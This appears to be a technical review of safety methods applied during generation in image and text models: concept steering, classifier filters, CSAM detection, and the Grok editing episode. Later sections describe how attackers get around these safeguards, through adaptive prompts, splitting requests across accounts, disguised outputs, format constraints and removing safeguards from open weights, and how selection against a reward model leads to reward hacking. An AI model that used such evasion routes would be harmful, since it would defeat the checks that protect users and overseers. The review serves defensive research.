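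For a single number with N = 0.1, P = 0.3, U = 0.4, s = 4 and λ = 0.01, ordinary guidance gives 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.9. SLD applies its correction because P − U is −0.1, which is below λ. With a constant of 1,000, μ reaches its maximum of 1, and the result is 0.1 + 4 × (0.2 − 0.3) = −0.3. If U were 0.2 instead, P − U would be 0.1, which is above λ, and the result would stay at 0.9.

SLD usually makes no corrections in the first few steps, so that the image's overall composition can form. It also carries part of its earlier corrections into later steps, which helps it remove unwanted content that fills much of the picture. Each diffusion step revises the whole image, so SLD can remove something that has already begun to appear, whereas a text decoder normally can't take back a token.

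The method needs no separate classifier. It relies on the model's own associations with the 20 terms to determine what to suppress, and Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that these associations may reflect the attitudes of the groups represented in the training data. They also advise against removing all inappropriate images from that data, because a model that has never learned a concept can't be steered away from it. As with the SConE text decoder, someone could reverse the steering to produce more of the unwanted content.

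Stable Diffusion also comes with a safety checker, a classifier that examines the finished image and withholds it if it looks inappropriate. SLD alters images but never withholds them, so a user whose harmless prompt would have produced a nude may get a clothed figure instead of no image. However, SLD doesn't test the result, so it can't guarantee that a finished image meets any particular definition of safe. Schramowski and colleagues recommend combining the two for sensitive applications, such as products for children.

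### The original test

To test SLD, the researchers collected prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica, an online gallery of generated images, for 26 words and phrases related to seven kinds of inappropriate content, and took the prompts for up to 250 images per search term. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. This collection, called I2P, is still a common benchmark.

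They generated ten images per prompt and flagged any image that tested positive on either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. The table gives the results for prompts in the sexual category, along with the effect on nudity the researchers observed at each strength.

| Setting | First steps left alone | λ | Images flagged | Effect on nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 35% | – |
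| Weak | 15 | 0 | 23% | May leave nudity in paintings |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 14% | Adds a bikini, for example |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 9% | Adds more clothing |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 6% | Adds still more, such as a dress |

Schramowski and colleagues also tested negative prompting, which replaces N with U in the ordinary formula. At 12%, it did slightly better in this category than SLD's medium setting, although they describe it as less effective than SLD. Its main disadvantage is that it changes pictures more than necessary.

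The 6% rate at the maximum setting is hard to interpret. The researchers estimate that the classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about the same rate, and they assume that most of the remaining flags were mistakes. Q16 also flags nonsexual content, so the rates for the sexual category include images flagged for other reasons.

Steering had little effect on how people rated image quality. With a separate set of ordinary prompts, people judged the steered image at least as good as the original in 62% to 64% of comparisons. Schramowski and colleagues interpret this as a slight preference for steering. But the figure includes ties, so it does not show which version people chose more often when they saw a difference.

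Users could get inappropriate images without asking for sexual ones. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of the I2P prompts, so a filter for offensive words would have stopped very few of them. In another experiment, the researchers generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using prompts such as "japanese body". On average, 35% of the images were nudes, but for Japan over 75% were. The training data was the likely cause. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for the 50 countries.

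The strong setting reduced the average to about 9% and the figure for Japan to 12%. Countries with high rates before steering still tended to have higher rates afterwards. This experiment comes closer than the main test to measuring sexualization, because it shows that the model generated nudity for some nationalities when the prompts had not asked for it.

### Newer steering methods

Later methods change where the steering acts, how strong it is or how the developer describes the unwanted content. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) steers more strongly when there is more evidence that the unwanted concept is present, and its tests also cover two newer versions of Stable Diffusion.

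In November 2026, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* proposed steering diffusion models with examples, which could specify a visual concept more precisely than a list of words. But needing examples would be a serious problem when trying to prevent child abuse images, since they are illegal to possess.

The original method is weak against prompts designed to get around it. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) found that SLD and SAFREE, a method that works on the prompt's representation, both remained vulnerable to two sets of such prompts. The paper's addition to these methods reduced the success rate of one set by a relative 80.8% for SLD and 72.2% for SAFREE. If half of the prompts had succeeded against SLD before the addition, nearly 10% would still succeed after it.

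Training can also suppress nudity. *SafeDiffusion-R1* trains the model further and reports that the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from the I2P prompts fell from 646 to 15. Other recent methods had already reduced it to between 18 and 23, so the improvement over them is small. The paper warns that such strict suppression may affect how the model draws related subjects.

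These results come from the methods' developers, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. The evidence against SLD comes from another team, but that team was presenting an improvement on it. Both *Decoupled Safety Control* and *SafeDiffusion-R1* used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so their results are easy to compare over time but less informative about the image generators people use now.

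### Sexual content in text

Sexual content in text is harder to count than nudity in images. The experiments with text guides described earlier mostly measured toxicity or harm in general. For example, Einbinder and colleagues' figures for harmless answers cover many subjects, and Tran and colleagues combined rules against 14 kinds of harm.

A decoder can fail completely on sexual content and still have a good overall safety score. If 3% of the prompts in a test ask for a sexualized description of a real person, a decoder could comply with all of them and still give safe answers to the other 97%. Similarly, if 2% of the harmless prompts are about contraception or puberty, a decoder that refuses all of them adds only two percentage points to its overall rate of false interventions. The combined results therefore don't establish how well guided decoding or a guard model prevents sexualization,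 or how many health and education questions it blocks. A test would have to report results for these groups separately.

Developers can reduce some false interventions by training on harmless text that resembles forbidden text. To train its moderation model on hate speech, OpenAI generated sentences from patterns such as "[subject] is selfish", using a demographic group as the subject in the hateful examples and an object, such as a black blanket, in the harmless ones. Adding 69,000 of these examples improved an earlier version's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. A developer could build similar pairs for sexual content, using the same anatomical words in a harmless description of symptoms and a sexual remark about a colleague.

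Sometimes it is best to stop sexual text before the model starts writing. OpenAI reports that some ChatGPT users upload child abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them. It checks uploads with hash matching, which compares them with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization. If either check detects an abuse image, there is no need to screen the description during decoding.

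### Checking images in deployed systems

For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a monitor that checks the text and images a user submits and stops the request if they break OpenAI's rules. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI describes the same final check for the later version, ChatGPT Images 2.5. Stable Diffusion's safety checker also checks finished images, but OpenAI runs its check on its own servers, where users can't switch it off.

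On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. A model card describes a model's training, performance and limitations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), vetted organizations can use the classifier for free, and it gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated. Hash matching can find only known images, so a service needs a classifier to find new ones.

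OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The partnership gave OpenAI access to restricted data from past cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the results by race. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. If the test images are representative, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

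Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing these figures. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would find about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that it about doubled. Human reviewers would have much less work, and fewer users would be falsely accused. The estimate doesn't include abusive images that both tools miss.

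Three companies tested the classifier separately and measured different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That rate depends on the company's rules for banning users as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

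### Grok's edits of real people

In early 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them nude or in sexually suggestive ways, according to The Washington Times (2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation, and several countries blocked Grok or began their own inquiries, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026).

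X had already limited image generation and editing the week before it announced a wider set of restrictions on January 14, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports. The announcement covered three layers of the service:

- **Editing:** X said that "technological measures" now prevented the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. This applied to all users.
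- **Payment:** Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account on X. X said this would help it hold people who abused the tool accountable.
- **Location:** X said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

The payment rule doesn't depend on what the image shows, and the location rule allows a request in one country and forbids the same request in another. X's description of the editing restriction, as quoted by DW, doesn't specify whether the measures acted on the request, the model or the finished picture. The episode therefore provides no evidence about how well steering works during generation.

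The restrictions did not work reliably at first. On the evening of the announcement, reporters used a free account in the separate Grok app to generate revealing images of a person in a bikini, according to a press report reposted by techyes (2026). A restriction on the Grok account on X would not necessarily cover the app, even if it worked perfectly there. TechSpot (2026) also mentions reports that the editing restriction was easy to bypass.

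X's rule also differs from the definitions in the image experiments. When SLD's medium setting replaces nudity with a bikini, NudeNet's count of exposed genitalia falls, which is a success on that test. The same bikini would break X's rule in an edited photograph of a real person. But the rule could also block someone from retouching a holiday photograph of a person in a swimsuit, and it would not cover a sexualized edit in which the person remains fully dressed.

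## Weak points under attack

The reporters who got round X's restrictions used an app where those restrictions did not seem to apply. Attackers generally look for cases a defence does not cover. Most of the results so far come from testing a decoding method on a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts to make the method fail.

### Low average error and high risk

Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the harm to expect from a system with attackers among its users:

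expected loss per use ≥ attack rate × success rate × loss

Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, 30% of attacks get a forbidden output, and each of those outputs causes $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is at least 0.0001 × 0.3 × $100,000 = $3 per use, or $3 million for every million uses. The system fails on only three uses in 100,000, so an operator who checked a random sample of 10,000 uses would have about a three-in-four chance of finding no failures.

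The bound holds no matter how rarely the system errs on ordinary prompts, and it applies to both decidable and undecidable rules. It assumes only that no use has a negative loss. A sound enforcer reduces the attack success rate to zero, but a zero success rate against one attacker does not prove that a defence is sound, because another attacker may succeed.

### Models outside the operator's control

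Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the decoding rule. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable and reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and the concern is highly motivated users.

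Without the decoding layer, the model returns to its base failure rate. In the InferenceGuard experiments, Beaver without the decoder still stayed within the safety budget far more often than Alpaca, because Beaver's safety training is in its weights. Further training can undo that protection too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open models to include the harm they could do after malicious fine-tuning.

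A developer can't recall weights after releasing them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends opening access in stages, and notes that monitoring and identity checks then fall to the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that run it. A company that runs the model could add a decoding rule to its service, but users who disliked the rule could run the model elsewhere.

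Open models can also weaken closed services, since attackers can study them for flaws that similar closed models share. An operator who published a guide would take the same risk, because attackers could test text against it without the operator noticing.

### Errors in the text a guide prefers

A guide can be accurate on ordinary text and still be wrong about the text it selects, because a decoder that picks the highest-scoring draft favours drafts whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

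Suppose a guide ranks a model's outputs correctly, except that the 5% with the highest scores are harmful. A single random draft has a 5% chance of being one of these. The chance rises to 40% for the highest-scoring of 10 drafts and 92% for the highest-scoring of 50. Sampling more drafts therefore raises the average score of the chosen output, but also the chance that it is one of these harmful ones.

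Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N sampling and some related methods, the true quality of the selected outputs either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. Quality can therefore rise to a peak and then fall while the guide's score keeps rising. They observed this rise and fall after training small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. They can locate the peak only by comparing the guide's scores with true scores on a sample of outputs. For a safety rule, people would usually have to supply those true scores.

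*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) assumes that the fall comes from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. Its remedy is pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that means expecting the worst where evidence is thin. With this change, results kept improving as the number of drafts grew.

Decoders that accept the first draft above a fixed threshold are less exposed, because allowing more drafts does not make them select more extreme ones. But Einbinder and colleagues' value filter falls back on the highest of 40 estimates when none passes. This is most likely on dangerous prompts, where an overestimate does the most damage.

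The same paper also tests random errors in the guide's estimates by adding noise twice as large as their normal variation within a response. With this noise, the share of harmless answers rose from 93.5% to 94.5% on the HH-RLHF conversations and fell from 93.5% to 87.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The filter tolerates this noise well, but an attack would produce a different kind of error. The noise is drawn afresh at every step, so a harmful answer that is rated too high at one token may be rated too low at the next. An attacker would look for text that the guide overrates from beginning to end.

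### Harm that the scored text does not show

Some outputs look harmless unless the reader also has the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this against safeguards at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The older system used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. Its replacement evaluates each part of the output together with the conversation that led to it.

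Both systems were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid people to attack them, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the new system's rate was about half the old one's. With only 15 vulnerabilities, chance could easily explain that difference. Attacks that worked on all eight questions also took longer to find on the new system, which is further evidence for its design. The four on the old system took 27 hours each on average, and the only one on the new system took 100 hours.

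A guide that reads the whole prefix also has this advantage, but a code agreed on elsewhere or a specially altered model could still hide harm from it.

Disguising an answer also makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured two attacks that disguise outputs on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on these questions, but it scored 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that lower the score even less.

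### Harm spread across several answers

Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can combine permitted answers into forbidden content. Suppose a rule forbids misleading reviews of medical evidence. In ten separate conversations, a user asks for accurate summaries of ten studies that found a benefit from a drug. The user then publishes them together and leaves out the thirty studies that found no benefit, so the accurate summaries form a misleading review.

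No method that judges one output at a time can stop a user from assembling individually safe summaries into a misleading review, because the assembled review never passes through the decoder. A doctor who asks for one of the summaries sends the same prompt and gets the same answer, so the decoder has to treat both users alike. Blocking the summary would be a false intervention against the doctor. A perfect guide wouldn't help, since the safety value of each summary really is 1.

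The argument also applies to rules that are not about meaning. Almost any text consists of harmless parts, down to single letters, and forbidding all the parts would make the model useless. But Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to know which parts to request and how they fit together. Someone who collects a forbidden text letter by letter must already know it, so they learn nothing from the model. The risk is greater when the parts contain the difficult knowledge and are easy to assemble.

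Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured the effect of splitting harmful questions into harmless-looking ones, using 50 multiple-choice questions about biology. GPT-5 answered correctly only 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mostly because it refused, but attackers who split the questions got 45% to 51% right.

### Constraints set by users

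Many services let developers require a particular output format, which gives them partial control of the decoder. A format can rule out safe outputs as well as badly formed ones, for example if it leaves no room for a refusal.

Suppose the base model refuses a request 99% of the time and gives a harmful answer 1% of the time. A user imposes a format that fits every harmful answer but only 1% of the refusals. The probability of a harmful answer in this format is 0.01, and the probability of a refusal in this format is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. If the decoder samples from the base model's distribution restricted to the format, about half of the answers are harmful.

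A guide may not catch the problem early. It learned to predict how the base model finishes a text when writing freely, so it may predict a refusal that the format no longer allows. To avoid relying on this prediction, the operator can also check the finished text and return an error if the model produces nothing that satisfies both the format and the safety rule.

Full control over the guide would be much worse, because a user could reverse the steering to produce harmful text, as researchers did with SConE.

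### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses attacks prepared without reference to the defence, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts to the defence, as a real attacker would. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences adaptively and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

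Researchers who build defences have found similar gaps. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that stopped nearly every attempt by a fixed attack failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker adapted. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examined defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let up to 50% of adaptive ones succeed. The choice of cases may explain part of this gap, since the fixed test covered 420 cases and the adaptive test covered 40 that were known to be vulnerable.

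Fixed tests can rank defences in the wrong order. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training the open model GPT-OSS-20B to resist prompt injection. The table gives the attack success rates for both, and for BarrierSteer, which corrects hidden states.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| BCT (training) | 4.4% | 57.4% |
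| Activation consistency training | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| BarrierSteer on Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 53% |

On a fixed test, BCT looks far better than activation consistency training, but it does worse against an adaptive attacker. Both still help, because the same kind of attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended models.

BarrierSteer usefully reports a result against an adaptive attack. Other papers on decoding with guarantees tested less. Kang and colleagues used attacks optimized against the unprotected model, Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work, and Einbinder and colleagues used ordinary prompts from public datasets in their main experiments. These three papers' results therefore don't show how often an attacker who had studied the decoder would succeed.

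### Rate limits, account monitoring and layered checks

When a decoder samples at random, every attempt gives an attacker a new chance of success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of ten attempts per account reduces this to about 10% for an attacker with one account, but an attacker with 30 accounts can still make 300 attempts.

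Account monitoring can also catch harm spread across answers. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. They measured detection by the probability that a harmful case scores higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this probability rose from 0.71 for prompts judged singly to 0.86 for users judged on their collected prompts. Attackers could still hide by adding many harmless requests, which led to more false alarms about ordinary users. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless requests can push harmful ones out of a record of recent prompts.

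This monitor assumes that the operator can link a user's requests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the operator can't link an attacker's accounts, nothing computed from the requests alone can reveal whether several accounts are pooling their answers, because the requests could be identical either way. This includes classifier scores and the model's internal activations, so a better guide would not help.

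In experiments, attackers needed about four separate pieces of work for each harmful task, and ordinary users also requested those pieces. If a monitor can't tell the two groups apart and may block only 1% of ordinary requests, it also blocks only 1% of the attacker's requests, so all four get through with a probability of 0.99⁴, or about 96%. All ten monitoring methods tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary requests. One attacker that learned from which requests were allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that kept to a fixed approach.

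The monitor has better prospects if most ordinary users who request these pieces have established accounts, because it can then apply a stricter standard to new accounts. But Sun and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears when attackers can retry and learn from the replies. They conclude that an operator needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks would reduce privacy and shut some people out.

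Layered checks help most when the layers make different mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues combined a classifier that reads text with a simple probe that reads the protected model's activations. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

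In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to the text classifier for a second check. Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack that worked on all eight questions. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, whereas an early prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) refused about 44%.

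That is strong evidence because it comes from people who were trying to break the system, but it doesn't prove that nobody can. Paid attackers had also failed to find an attack that worked on every question against an earlier layered version. Experts outside the programme later found such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The tests also covered only classifiers that block a response, not ones that steer it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding the classifiers' signals into token sampling.

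## Decoding-time constraints compared with output moderation and with training

A developer who has a classifier for unsafe text can use it to check a model's answers, to steer the decoder, or to supply the reward for further training. The classifier's mistakes carry over into all three uses. The choice affects how much computation each answer takes, how long the user waits, what replaces a rejected answer, and whether a downloaded copy of the model keeps the protection.

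### One classifier, used as a filter or as a guide

A filter that resamples after each rejection produces the same distribution of answers as an ideal guided decoder with the same classifier, so moving the classifier into the decoder does not help it detect anything it would otherwise miss.

The user's experience also depends on whether the system replaces rejected answers or only blocks them. Suppose 80% of the base model's answers to a prompt are safe and 20% are harmful. Suppose also that the classifier wrongly rejects an eighth of the safe answers (10% of all answers) and wrongly accepts a quarter of the harmful ones (5% of all answers).

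| What the user gets | Base model | Filter that blocks | Filter that resamples, or ideal decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 80% | 70% | 93% |
| Harmful answer | 20% | 5% | 7% |
| Error message | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Replacing rejected answers gives the user more safe answers than blocking does, but also more harmful ones, because the classifier may mistakenly accept a harmful draft each time the model tries again. An error message may be better for questions about weapons, while a different continuation is more useful when a story has drifted into a sexual description of a real person. Einbinder and colleagues point out that blocking an answer does not determine what the model should write instead.

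The paper's own decoder works like a filter that rejects and resamples single tokens. Rejecting a token wastes far less computation than rejecting a whole answer, but the classifier has to judge the answer before most of it has been generated.

### Judging text before it is finished

On existing benchmarks, classifiers lose only a little accuracy when they read text as it arrives. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba describe two kinds of guard model, one that reads a whole response and one that labels each token as it comes in. They used F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe responses found. On seven English test sets, the 8-billion-parameter versions averaged 83.9 for whole responses and 81.1 for streaming. (Both averages use whichever of two strictness settings suited each test set better, so an operator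 with a single setting should expect less.)

The definition of "unsafe" made a much bigger difference. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat such texts as safe. When Zhao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter whole-text version on prompts, counting controversial ones as unsafe raised its score on one test set from 76.0 to 91.4 and lowered it on another from 81.3 to 68.8. The two test sets had different standards, and no single setting suited both. The model's category for sexual content is also very broad, including any sexual reference or description featuring individuals, so it would cover both a love scene and a leering remark about a colleague.

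Training the streaming version required finding where each unsafe response first became unsafe. Several models continued the response from each token. A token marked the start of unsafe text if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe and a larger model also judged the text so far to be unsafe by itself. The streaming version therefore learns to detect violations that have already happened, whereas a guide has to anticipate them.

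The filter from Kavumba and colleagues forecasts harm instead, so it estimates nearly the same quantity as a guide, although the continuations in its training data did not come from the model it would protect. This filter and Qwen3Guard, both with 8 billion parameters, were tested on the same 813 unsafe responses, in which people had marked the sentence where each response became unsafe. The forecasting filter flagged 92.6% of the responses by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9% completely. Qwen3Guard flagged 89.9% by then and missed 7.9%. Both wrongly flagged about 4.5% of harmless responses from another test set, so forecasting did not lead to more false alarms. But 91% of the unsafe responses became unsafe in their first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about how well a filter can forecast a violation several sentences ahead.

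Kavumba and colleagues also tried training the filter on the worst grade among the 16 continuations of each prefix instead of the average. It then flagged 95.1% of unsafe responses in time, but the false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

A streaming filter can raise a false alarm at every token. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares several such filters and counts a response as unsafe if the filter flags it at any point. Under that rule, a filter that wrongly flags one token in 10,000, with independent errors, would stop 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token responses. Qwen3Guard reduces the problem by acting only after two unsafe labels in a row. This would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but a classifier that mislabels one token is likely to mislabel the next.

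Streaming filters also use less computation than repeated runs of a whole-text guard. An operator could monitor a response by rerunning a whole-text guard after every 32 tokens, but the guard would reread everything each time. For a response of 3,200 tokens, it would read about 162,000 tokens, 50 times as many as a streaming filter. Kavumba and colleagues measured streaming decisions at between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds each, always less than the time the protected model took to generate its next token.

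### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's filters have been tested against more determined attackers than those in these benchmarks. For the first version of *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One list permits naming common medications and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for each category, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

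At every token, the output classifier predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the prediction exceeds a threshold. Anthropic trained the classifier much as one would train a model to guide the choice of tokens, but used it to filter answers.

The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One seemed to, but the classifier had flagged the answer and a software error then let up to 128 more tokens through, so the user still received harmful text. A decoding method depends on its surrounding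 software in the same way.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and stopped over 95% of a set of automated attacks. But the paid attackers tested only the prototype, so the 2025 results do not show that a single system was both robust and practical.

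The 2026 successor comes closer. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with computing costs relative to their own version of the earlier system.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
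| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the final one would add less than 1%. It needs less because its probe uses activations that the protected model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

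The figures for robustness are less certain. The final system's rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. Even if its true rate were the same as the rate for the design above it in the table, attackers would have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability.

The probe's training also shows why a good filter may not make a good guide. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, but one turns harmful while the other stays safe. Ordinary training on whole-answer labels would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening. That score is right for a guide, since the chance of a safe ending is 0.5, but it could cause a filter that stops an answer at the first high score to block harmless text. Cunningham and colleagues therefore changed the training so that the probe can give the opening a low score and score high only when the harm appears.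 They suggest feeding the probe's scores into the decoder in future work, but these scores would give little information about where an opening is likely to lead.

Reading activations may also be necessary for some models. Ball and colleagues proved that filters without access to a model's internals can miss hidden requests, then extended the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. An attacker could hide a request in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. If the watermark survives all the edits the filter may make, an altered model could still read the request. This altered model may be contrived, like those in their other proofs.

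### Where a filter becomes a decoder

A streaming filter can make the model rewrite a passage instead of stopping the answer. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer hidden from the user, and a guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard detects a problem, the system deletes the buffer, returns the model to its earlier state and has it rewrite the passage, up to five times.

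The researchers tested several ways of rewriting the passage, including ARGS and contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of an "uncensored" version of the same model. They also introduced "introspection", in which the model writes a short criticism of its own answer, starting with an apology, and then continues.

The tests ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, on prompts from BeaverTails. Without steering, 12.3% of its responses were harmful. The table compares steering every token with steering only after the guard finds a problem. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred Qwen's response to one that GPT-4o had written.

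| Method | Harmful, every token | Quality, every token | Harmful, on demand | Quality, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | 6.6% | 0.01% | 4.6% | 49.6% |
| ARGS | 11.6% | 53.1% | 6.6% | 56.2% |
| Introspection | – | – | 4.5% | 56.0% |

Contrastive decoding at this strength ruined nearly every answer when it acted on every token. When used only on demand, it left most harmless text unchanged and prevented more harm, probably because the guard could reject the new text and trigger another attempt. With introspection, users waited an average of 57 tokens. The initial buffer accounts for 40 of these, so the system rewrote a passage about 43 times per 100 responses.

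If the rewriting step is plain resampling, a system with a one-token buffer filters tokens as Einbinder and colleagues' decoder does, and one with a buffer as long as the answer is an ordinary output filter that resamples. A longer buffer gives the guard more text to judge and lets the system undo more, but the user waits longer for the first words. With a 40-token buffer, the system can't retract a sentence that turns out to be harmful two paragraphs later.

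As with other decoders that limit retries, the operator needs a refusal ready in case the last attempt fails. Otherwise, the system may have to release text that the guard has rejected five times.

### The shared target of training and decoding

Developers often train models for safety with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a classifier or reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model. The training objective is to maximize

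λ × average reward − KL divergence from the base model

where λ sets the importance of the reward. The best possible solution gives each complete output the probability

P(output | prompt) × exp(λ × r(output)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the exponential tilt, applied to whole outputs instead of single tokens.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that only the tilted distribution maximizes the objective. For any model, the objective equals ln Z minus the KL divergence between that model and the tilted distribution. Z does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *EXACT* (2026), a paper about personalizing models at decoding time, derives the same formula for the tilted distribution using calculus.

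A decoder can reach the same distribution without training if it replaces V with a slightly different value, the average of exp(λ × r) over the base model's continuations of a prefix. It multiplies each token's probability by the average for the prefix that ends in that token. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) states the solution step by step using the logarithms of such averages, which are known as soft values.

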